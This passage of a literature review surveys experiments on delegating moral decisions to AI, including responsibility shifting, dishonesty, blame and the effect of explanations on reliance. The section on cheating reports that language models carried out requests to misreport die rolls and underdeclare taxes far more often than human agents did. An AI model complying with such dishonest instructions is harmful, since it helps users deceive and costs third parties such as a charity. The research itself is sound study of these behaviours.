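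The AI led the human delegate by 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and by 14 when it was real. A survey that only asked people to imagine the choice would have understated the AI's lead by more than half.

### Responsibility shifting and convenient beliefs

Responsibility shifting means delegating a decision in order to feel, or be held, less responsible for it. Economists have studied it for years in people who delegate to other people. Hüholt and Szech cite experiments in which onlookers punished a selfish decision less when the person who benefited from it had let someone else make it.

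They argue that AI suits this purpose especially well because nobody can say how good it is at moral decisions. A person who wants to escape a hard choice can easily believe that a machine will judge better, which is difficult to claim of a random stranger. Economists call this kind of ambiguity "moral wiggle room" because it lets people avoid a duty and still think well of themselves.

To test the idea, the researchers asked everyone in the larger experiment to rate AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 2.81 when the delegate was an AI and the donation was real, and 2.63 when the delegate was an AI and the donation was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, they averaged 2.47 in both versions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups held different opinions of AI beforehand. Ratings of AI's capacity to feel also rose from 1.70 to 1.83 when the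 AI was the delegate and the donation was real, but ratings of its capacity to think and plan did not. Bigman and Gray had found that people see almost no capacity for feeling in machines, so participants adjusted the belief that most discouraged them from delegating.

This is the most interesting finding in the study and also one of the smallest. The difference is 0.18 points (Cohen's d = 0.17), and even the higher average is below the midpoint of the scale. The difference may also arise because participants reasonably infer that an AI works if a university lets it spend real money, whereas they have no such evidence about an imaginary one.

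Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports later experiments that fit the self-serving interpretation better. People who wanted to protect their existing views were especially likely to skip the explanation of an AI's decision when it conflicted with their own judgement.

The ratings of responsibility are harder to interpret. People who delegated to another person felt less responsible than people who decided themselves, by 0.76 points out of 5, and the gap was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that AI relieves people of responsibility more effectively. But their regression implies that average ratings were nearly the same for people who delegated to an AI (3.13) and people who delegated to a person (3.21). Two-thirds of the extra gap arises because people who kept the decision felt more responsible when the alternative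 was an AI (4.13 against 3.97). Perhaps the less committed participants delegated to the AI, so those who still decided themselves were more conscientious. Hüholt and Szech also acknowledge that they can't tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible delegated.

### Cheating through a machine

Responsibility shifting should also make people behave worse, since they can leave the wrongdoing to the machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

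In one experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to report them. The researchers varied how people gave the instructions.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

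People who write the rules have to spell out the lie, for example that the program should report a six whenever the die shows a two, while people who set a dial to profit can let the program work out how to earn it. Köbis and colleagues argue that the vaguer methods make cheating easier because people never have to tell the machine, or themselves, exactly what they want.

The dial probably exaggerates the effect. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. Offering profit as a setting may also have made choosing it seem legitimate. But some of the effect is certainly real. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this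 group cheated to the fullest extent, while only 5% of those who reported for themselves cheated at all.

A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the method gave them better cover for cheating, but about half delegated with each method. Those who did were almost as honest as people who had been required to delegate. People cheated more once they were using the machine, but they don't seem to have turned to it in order to cheat.

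#### Asking a machine and asking a person

People don't clearly ask machines to be more dishonest than they ask other people to be. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of agent. When the researchers replaced the die roll with a tax return, where undeclared income cost the Red Cross a donation, participants told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and told people to declare 85.0%.

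The human and machine agents differed far more. In the die-roll task, 42% of human agents carried out a request to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% of the machines, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. Still, these models were much less likely than people to refuse when someone delegated a dishonest act to them.

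After trying all three arrangements, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Even most of those who had cheated said this. In the donation experiments, too, the machine changed what some people did, but most preferred to do the task themselves.

### ChatGPT in the dictator game

Dishonest reporting mostly cheats the experimenter, but choices in the dictator game affect another player. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to the other, who has no say. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave players $10 to divide and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient the payment code. About 35% of players chose this option, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

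Players who chose to involve ChatGPT gave significantly less. Prior selfishness probably doesn't explain this, because players with a more generous disposition, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more guilt to offload. They also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same steps, to separate the effect of an apparently responsible agent from that of having any machine in between. Players who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it.

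Another experiment on the dictator game found the opposite. The German research centre RC Trust (2026) reports first results from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis in which participants set the rules, goals, training data or prompts for an AI that played on their behalf. Those who delegated made more generous choices in the dictator game than those who played for themselves. In three other games, in which two players do best by cooperating, delegation made people less cooperative. Across all the games, people were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more money.

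The designs differ too much to say which result is typical. Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to state in advance how their agent should behave, and people may be more generous when they write a policy than when they handle the money themselves. ChatGPT only delivered a decision that the player had already made. Delegation changed how people treated each other in each study, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the task and on what the machine does in it.

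### Whether a machine takes the blame

People who delegate a decision to feel less responsible may manage to do so and still be blamed by others. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people are blamed less when a machine fails. In the experiment, 149 students solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either a fellow student or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the students did. The other participant could then raise or cut the decider's earnings by up to €4.

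After a successful outcome, it made no reliable difference who had done the work. After a failure, the average adjustments were as follows.

| Available delegate | Decider used own work | Decider delegated |
|---|---|---|
| A person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| An algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

All four averages are rewards, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Students gave significantly more to deciders whose algorithm had failed than to deciders who had failed by themselves (p = 0.041), but the difference was not significant when the delegate was a person (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines shield delegators from punishment better than people do.

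That conclusion depends on a comparison the researchers didn't test. After a failure, delegating to the algorithm brought an extra 44 cents and delegating to a person brought an extra 10, so the algorithm gave about 35 cents more protection. I estimate from the two p-values that the standard error of that difference is about 27 cents. If machines and people gave the same protection, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about one time in five.

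The students don't seem to have expected any protection. They delegated to the algorithm in 56.2% of cases and to a person in 46.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. But it is about as large as the gap in the donation experiments, and 149 students were too few to detect a gap of that size reliably. Students who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to the algorithm or to a person.

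Other evidence contradicts the idea that machines are good scapegoats. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers in which onlookers rewarded delegators less for choosing a machine than for choosing a person. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that working with an AI can increase the blame a human receives. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful error, such as rejecting qualified loan applicants from a protected group, with no sign of which member had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, they rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being the human in the team.

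Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People think an AI does what its makers and users set it up to do, so they see the human beside it as the one who could have acted otherwise. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, and participants only imagined the bank scenario. But if the pattern holds, the arrangement most people say they want, in which AI assists and a person decides, also leaves that person with most of the blame. Someone worried about blame may then see full delegation as safer.

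### Deciders and onlookers

The donation experiments conflict less than they first seem to with the polls and permissibility ratings, in which people object to machines making moral decisions. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final call on matters such as parole, and between 17% and 30% of participants delegated the donation to an AI, so both groups are minorities. But the donation experiments do contradict the idea that people would always rather have a human decide than a machine. There are three possible reasons why they came out differently.

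Someone watching a moral decision wants it made well and wants somebody to answer for it, while the person making it may also want to be rid of the decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, observed both roles in one experiment. Nearly 3,000 people played five economic games in pairs for real money, and in some versions one player could let ChatGPT decide. Players delegated 38% of decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the other player wouldn't.

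Players trusted and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. They were willing to trust the other player with money in 74% of cases when a person made the decision and in 62% when ChatGPT did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. When players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT.

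Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who judged decisions about money as onlookers rather than players. Participants rated how appropriate each decision would seem to others, and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer. They rated ways of dividing money as less appropriate when a language model made the split on someone's behalf than when the person did, although the most common answer stayed the same. They also rated it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's, but had no objection to a machine rejecting an unfair offer. Similarly, consumers in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* were more comfortable with an AI that enforces ethical rules than with one that sets them.

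People's views therefore depend on their role, and the same person could delegate a decision to AI yet resent someone else for doing so. Hüholt and Szech cite a study of a fictional layoff that found a similar split. People affected by the decision tended to prefer a human decision-maker, while interviews suggested that those who had to decide were drawn to AI mainly because it relieved them of responsibility.

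The second reason is that the studies used different alternatives to the machine. Bigman and Gray compared it with a doctor, a colonel or a committee of experts, whereas Hüholt and Szech compared it with an anonymous participant. Hüholt and Szech reply that expertise matters little in a dilemma with no right answer. Yet nearly half of the students who delegated to the AI expected it to make a better decision, so many people evidently think some deciders are better than others. If the human delegate had been an experienced aid worker, the AI's lead might have shrunk or vanished. The participants' role can't explain that lead, because participants in both groups were deciders.

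The third is the stakes, about which the experiments provide the least evidence. Hüholt and Szech tried to make the choice more painful for half of the students by asking which of two donation vouchers to destroy, instead of which charity to support. Delegation to the AI hardly changed (16.2% against 17.7%), but the consequences hardly changed either, because destroying one voucher still leaves the other charity with its money. The German students who chose between an algorithm and human experts avoided the algorithm more when the task was more serious, which suggests that fewer people would delegate a parole decision than a $7 donation. A parole board would also normally learn if a prisoner it released went on to hurt someone, while people who delegated the donation knew they would never hear what became of it.

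## Whether explanations make people more willing to rely on AI

In the donation experiments, between 17% and 30% of participants let an AI choose for them even though the researchers told them nothing about the AI. They evidently did not need an explanation. The claim about explanations is that more of the remaining participants would let an AI decide if it gave its reasons.

Surveys that ask whether people want explanations can't show that explanations would make people delegate more or decide better. A job applicant may ask why an AI ranked them low, get an answer and still think a person should choose. A loan officer may find the AI's reasons convincing and so turn down a customer whom the AI has misjudged.

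### How much people want explanations

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured public demand for interpretable AI in seven studies with 2,475 participants, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Computer scientists call an AI interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. The researchers used the plainer word "explainable" and told participants that it meant someone could explain the decisions in non-technical terms.

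In their first study, 170 Americans read about 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read that the AI made the decision and half that it only recommended one, but the median was 4 in both groups. In the Rutgers survey, by contrast, far more people would let AI assist with a decision than make it. Wanting an explanation therefore seems to be different from wanting human control.

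The next two studies used samples that matched the U.S. and British populations, and the average rating was about 3.7 in both countries. People rated explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points more important when the AI gave out something scarce. High-stakes uses differ from low-stakes ones in many other ways, so the researchers also varied the stakes within the same use. For example, 84 people rated an AI that allocates vaccines when a lot depended on the vaccine and when little did. High stakes added 0.85 points and scarcity added 0.49, so both seem to make people want explanations more.

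Respondents can give ratings like these without giving anything up, and an explanation sounds like a good thing to have. For *Do We Need Explainable AI in Companies?*, Weitz, Dang and André (2022) surveyed 50 employees of German companies, most of them experts or managers. Respondents rated the importance of explainable AI to companies at 6.05 out of 7 on average, although 37.5% had never heard the term before the survey. They had just read a definition according to which explainable AI will enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the technology, which probably encouraged high ratings.

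### When explanations cost accuracy

A better measure of how much people value explanations is how much accuracy they would give up for them. A formula that predicts someone's health from age, weight and a few other facts is easy to explain. A deep learning system is sometimes more accurate because it can use interactions among hundreds of variables, which nobody can follow. On some problems, simple models are just as accurate, so there is no trade-off.

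Nussberger and colleagues asked people to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average, participants favored accuracy. With the midpoint coded as 0 and a preference for accuracy as negative, the average was −0.36 among 112 participants recruited online and −0.32 in a sample of 1,344 people that matched the U.S. population.

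So people put accuracy first, but not by much. The published test statistic for the larger sample (t = 19.00, from 6,720 answers) gives the spread of the answers:

standard deviation = (0.32 / 19.00) × √6,720 ≈ 1.38

The average lean towards accuracy was therefore 0.32 / 1.38, or about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. This is surprising, because the explainable end of the slider stood for a system that is always wrong or no better than guessing. Many participants probably read that end less literally, as a general preference for openness. The researchers suspect a bias in the other direction, towards accuracy, because they had defined it as making fewer mistakes and people dislike mistakes.

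High stakes strengthened people's preference for accuracy over explanations by 0.42 points in the smaller study. In the larger study, where each person saw only one level of stakes, the shift was 0.28 points, which is negligible relative to the spread (d = 0.06). People thus want both explanations and accuracy more when a decision is serious, but on average they would rather give up the explanation than the accuracy.

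#### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how two citizens' juries voted after five days of deliberation. The juries met in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, with 18 members of the public each. Jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems to use in each. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system.

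| System | Diagnosing a stroke | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' comments suggest they considered whether the decision had a right answer and whether the person affected could use the reasons. They saw no single best person for a job, so they cared less about accuracy in recruitment. A rejected applicant could learn from an explanation, and so could an offender trying to change. The jurors also expected the data on past hiring and past offending to be biased, and thought explanations would help people notice the bias. The seriousness of the decision can't explain their preferences, because a criminal case and a stroke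 are both serious.

The kidney vote is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation claim. Giving a kidney to one patient means another goes without it, so allocation is a moral decision, yet 33 of 36 jurors chose the system that gave no explanations. One comment from a group discussion in Coventry was that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", though patients who don't get a kidney might want to know more. The jurors seem to have seen the task as finding the best medical match, and one praised the system because it "shortlists on organ suitability alone". If people see a moral decision as technical, they may not ask for reasons.

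The witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a Stroke Association support worker, who could speak for the people an inaccurate system would harm. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from any rejected applicants or defendants. The recruitment votes also differed by city: 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

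### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main source of it.

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) reports an experiment in which 320 participants each read about an AI that helped to plan meals and one that helped to set prison sentences. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the process, including whether one could examine the model and understand exactly why it made a decision. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the process at 2.4 for trustworthiness when the model was interpretable and 2.1 when it was a "black box" (d of about 0.4). Saying where the training data came from and how the developers had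 tested the model made a slightly larger difference (2.4 against 2.0). Whether a person or the AI made the final decision had no reliable effect on trustworthiness.

An average of 2.4 is still just below the middle of the scale, so interpretability made people less suspicious but, on average, not favorable. Participants also never saw an explanation, only a sentence promising that one was possible. A real explanation could be confusing or show that the AI relied on something silly.

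### Whether people hand over more

People may trust a system more and still not let it decide. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) directly studied the decision to delegate and proposed that it depends on four factors: the person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, the risk involved, and trust in the AI. They split trust into the AI's perceived ability, whether it shares the person's values, and interpretability.

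The researchers drew up 100 tasks, from serving on a jury to reading a child a bedtime story. About 1,000 people recruited online rated one task each. Half rated it as a task they would do themselves, and half as one they would ask somebody else to do. They then chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, or full automation. The most common choice was a person leading with help from AI. No task had an average that rounded to full automation.

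The table shows how strongly some of the ratings correlated with the wish to delegate.

| What participants rated | Task they would do | Task for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task reliably | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| AI will protect my interests and share my values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The task needs social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| The task needs creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Failure would do substantial harm | n.s. | −0.11 |
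| I need to understand the AI's reasons to trust it | n.s. | n.s. |

People delegated more when they thought the AI was capable and on their side. How much they felt they needed an explanation had no detectable effect on delegation. With nearly 500 answers in each half of the survey, any correlation stronger than about 0.09 would have been significant at the usual threshold, so any link must be very weak. The harm a failure would do barely mattered either. Its correlation with delegation was −0.11, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. This is one more reason to doubt that people delegate only low-risk tasks.

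This result is limited evidence, because the statement about reasons measures whether people feel they need explanations, and nobody in the survey received one. People who called explanations necessary didn't want to delegate less, as they should have if a lack of explanations were the main thing holding people back. But the survey never said whether the AI would explain itself, so someone who assumed it would could call explanations essential and still want to delegate.

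Across three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, found that people preferred delegating to an AI rather than to another person, especially when the decision could bring losses. In the third study, they also varied whether participants could see the delegate's process. Seeing it made people delegate more to humans but not more to AI.

One possible reason is that people wonder about a human agent's motives, and seeing how the agent works reassures them. They have less reason to suspect a machine of self-interest. The bank customers, for example, saw fewer ulterior motives in an AI than in an executive. Another possibility is that the people willing to use the AI had already chosen it, so transparency could add little.

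Some people may keep a decision simply because they like making it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. They suggest that much of what researchers call algorithm aversion is a general preference for deciding for oneself rather than distrust of AI. If they are right, explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't address these people's reason for keeping the decision, and it could even make them less willing to delegate. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, had 557 business students make organisational decisions with AI recommendations. Detailed explanations left the students feeling less autonomous, perhaps because a recommendation is harder to overrule when it comes with reasons.

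None of these experiments fully tests whether explanations make people more willing to delegate moral decisions to AI. A full test would need a real explanation of a moral decision and a real choice about delegating it. People would also have to read the explanation, and Hüholt found that those who want to protect their own view tend to skip it.

### How explanations can lead people into mistakes

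Most research on explanations concerns people who already have an AI adviser and must decide whether to follow it. Explanations are meant to help them tell good advice from bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the law school admission test.

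In the beer-review task, each participant judged 50 reviews. The researchers chose them so that the AI got 42 right (84%), close to the 82% people managed alone. If the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, they could have done well by copying it. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. All participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and they earned a bonus for getting more than 90% correct, which they could not reach by always agreeing with the AI.

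Participants who saw the answer and the confidence score got 89% right, better than people or the AI achieved alone. When the explanation was added, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also brought no significant gain in the other two tasks. For the reviews, one of the researchers also picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, in case the automatic highlights were too poor to be useful, but these were no better.

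The total combines two opposing effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, participants who saw an explanation were right more often when the AI was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made all of the advice more persuasive and so increased overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong.

This can leave the total unchanged. In an example with invented numbers, the AI is right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about 8.

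| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 40 of 42 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| With explanation | 41 of 42 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 41 + 4 = 45 |

The participant scores 90% with or without the explanation. But the explanation reduces the share of the AI's errors that they catch from 63% to 50%, and catching errors is the main reason for keeping a person involved.

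Whether such an explanation helps overall depends on how good the AI is. Suppose that people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the example, but the AI is right about only 30 of the 50 reviews:

confidence score only: 30 × 40/42 + 20 × 5/8 = 41.1 correct

with explanation: 30 × 41/42 + 20 × 4/8 = 39.3 correct

With the explanation, people now get almost two fewer answers right. If the AI were right about 48 of the 50, the same calculation would give 47.0 correct answers without the explanation and 47.9 with it. Making an AI more persuasive therefore helps if it is nearly always right but does harm if it is often wrong.

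This may be why earlier experiments were more encouraging. Bansal and colleagues reviewed studies that had found a benefit from explanations, and in those they could compare, the AI alone had outperformed the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time (guessing gives 50%), the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. People in that position gain from anything that makes them follow the AI more often, whether or not they understand it better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts and finds that all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. This is good evidence that explanations can help, but it doesn't show whether they help people judge the advice or just make them more likely to accept it.

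People's impressions are a poor guide to which of these is happening. Among the participants who judged beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked phrases said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The corresponding figures for the law school questions were 63% and 45%. Their accuracy had not significantly improved, but a company that surveyed its users would conclude that the explanations work.

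The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer there made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. People working alone were right about most of the reviews the AI got wrong, so participants may have noticed early that the AI could be obviously wrong and learned to rely on it less.

#### Trust and responsibility as the route to overreliance

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the reasons behind this pattern. In their online experiment, 200 people sorted items by price, first on their own and then with an AI's recommendation. Some also saw which features had influenced the AI. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

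Explanations had two opposing effects in the study. They made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer. But the same people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up correct answers more often. Explanations had no comparable effect on how often people accepted a correction they needed.

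The evidence for these routes comes from a mediation analysis, which, like Bigman and Gray's, can't prove causation. Still, the finding about responsibility deserves attention because some people delegate moral decisions to feel less responsible. An explanation might give them an excuse, since they may feel they no longer need their own reasons if they can cite the AI's.

### What the newer reviews add

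Bansal and colleagues tested AI systems that each did one narrow task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed experiments with generative AI, which includes today's language models. They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI on its own, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Gains over people working alone were larger in studies that included explanations (p = 0.002). They were also larger where the AI outperformed people, so explanations may have helped simply by leading people to follow a stronger AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because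 studies that include explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. When they compared the combination with the better of the two, they found a benefit from dividing up the work but none from explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think that researchers have mostly tested explanations under conditions where explanations can't work. They reexamined 74 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI, from an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session. Only 10 of the 74 gave any participants the right answers.

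When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, the combination did 0.30 better, though this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations become useful once people can check them against results and learn which kinds tend to accompany mistakes.

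That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across studies, and none of the 74 experiments randomly assigned feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave their participants feedback after every review, and explanations still added nothing beyond the confidence score.

If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations are poorly suited to moral decisions. People could read an AI's reasons for years without learning how much weight to give them, because they get little or no feedback on whether the AI was right. Someone who judges beer reviews can find out at once whether the AI was wrong, but nobody can tell a participant in the donation experiments whether the single mosquito net or the seven doses of vitamin A was the right choice. A parole board gets partial feedback at best, because it may learn that a prisoner it released has reoffended but never learns what a prisoner it kept inside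 would have done.

### Which objections an explanation could answer

If someone refuses AI because they doubt its accuracy, an explanation can help by showing that a decision rests on a bad reason, such as a hiring system marking people down for a gap in their career. But a track record addresses the doubt more directly. In Bigman and Gray's direct comparison, most people chose HealthComp over the doctor after learning that it succeeded 95% of the time, without any explanation of how it worked. Perceived ability was also the best predictor of delegation in Lubars and Tan's survey.

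Explanations are better suited to doubts about fairness, which are often about which facts the system took into account. Several of Ashoori and Weisz's participants worried that an AI trained on past sentencing decisions would repeat past discrimination. An explanation that lists the factors behind a sentence gives a defendant something to check and dispute, which a good overall success rate doesn't. The defendant may still not spot discrimination, though, because a system can discriminate through factors that look innocent, such as a person's address.

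Explanations can also make it harder for people to blame a machine for their own decisions. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which officials gave COVID-19 vaccines to administrators before frontline health workers and blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was in fact a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Publishing the formula would have removed that excuse, but it would not have settled who was responsible for the mistake. One of the Coventry groups similarly asked who would be responsible for a wrong stroke diagnosis. Making somebody accountable takes a rule about who is in charge, and an explanation can at most help that person do the job.

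An explanation could make people who dislike the way machines reason even less willing to rely on AI. If they suspect that an insurer's algorithm weighs their medicine against a measurable outcome, an honest explanation would confirm it. In Dietvorst and Bartels's experiment, telling people that a human employee would maximise outcomes made them warier of the employee.

Explanations are least useful to people who object that a machine can't feel, or who find its use morally repugnant. Ashoori and Weisz's participants raised empathy and morality only about prison sentences, never about meal plans. One thought that no AI could make a moral decision "no matter how good the data". Another expected a process that used AI to produce a fair sentence, but was uneasy because it would leave no way to ask the judge for leniency. A complete list of the AI's reasons would have explained the sentence without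 giving this person anyone to ask for a shorter one.

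## Explainable AI in medicine and under the law

Medicine is a fairer test than prison sentencing of the claim that explanations help, because many medical decisions have high stakes and a technical answer. Whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on anyone's values, and a biopsy can show whether the doctor or the software was right. An explanation is more likely to help when people's doubts are about accuracy. Hospitals also make moral decisions, such as who gets the last intensive care bed, and European law gives patients stronger rights over some of these moral decisions than over most diagnoses.

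### Patients who see themselves as exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use an automated healthcare provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. Differences in performance also mattered less to them when the provider was automated. The reluctance appeared in both real and hypothetical choices, whether people judged one provider or compared two.

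The researchers attribute the reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular to a patient. Someone who thinks her migraines are unusual may expect software to give her advice suited to the average migraine patient. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique, and a mediation analysis linked the worry to the resistance. Neither result rules out that people dislike medical AI for other reasons and cite this worry as a justification.

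Three further experiments by Longoni and colleagues are better evidence, because the researchers changed the situation and the resistance disappeared. This happened when they presented the AI's care as personalised, when people chose for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The last result agrees with Bigman and Gray's finding that most people wanted a doctor to decide with advice from a computer system.

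The experiment on choosing for others is the most informative, because someone who finds medical AI morally repugnant should object to it for a stranger as much as for themselves, and the participants did not. They seem to have doubted that the AI would suit their own case. Players in the economic games delegated to ChatGPT but trusted others less for doing so, and they too were wary of a machine that decided about them. Bystanders did object when HealthComp operated on Jason, but that story was about who may risk a child's life.

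Uniqueness neglect, the worry that software will overlook a patient's individual circumstances, is specific enough that an explanation could answer it. Software may use hundreds of facts from a patient's record, more than a doctor can consider in a ten-minute appointment, though it can't use something only the doctor noticed. Showing the patient which of her details affected the result would address the worry more directly than an overall success rate.

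*Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020), a reply to a critical commentary, describes the resistance as one of several considerations people weigh. On this view, a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh it, as HealthComp's better record did for most people in Bigman and Gray's direct comparison.

### Overestimating how well we understand doctors

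Patients often call medical AI a "black box". *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) argues that another part of the problem is that people think they understand how a human doctor decides when they don't. Most patients couldn't say how a dermatologist tells a harmless mole from a dangerous one, but they can imagine a person looking closely at it, and that feels like understanding. The paper tests this idea in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people.

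Only some participants got a brief explanation of how the provider reaches its decisions. Cadario (2020) presented these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, at a conference before the article appeared.

| | Human provider | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding, no explanation | 5.31 | 4.20 | 1.10 |
| Feeling of understanding, with explanation | 5.79 | 5.71 | 0.08 |
| Willingness to use, no explanation | 5.18 | 4.61 | 0.57 |
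| Willingness to use, with explanation | 5.32 | 5.31 | 0.01 |

The explanation raised willingness to use the algorithm by 0.70 points and closed the gap between the algorithm and the human provider. This is the strongest support so far for the explanation claim because some participants received a real explanation, whereas no one in Lubars and Tan's survey of delegation did.

The result is narrower than the claim. Willingness to use the algorithm was already 4.61 without any explanation, above the midpoint of 4, so the explanation removed a mild hesitation, not a refusal. The ratings measure intentions rather than actual use. Medical decisions of this kind also have right answers, and a patient reassured by an explanation of how software examines a mole might feel no better about software that decides whose operation to postpone.

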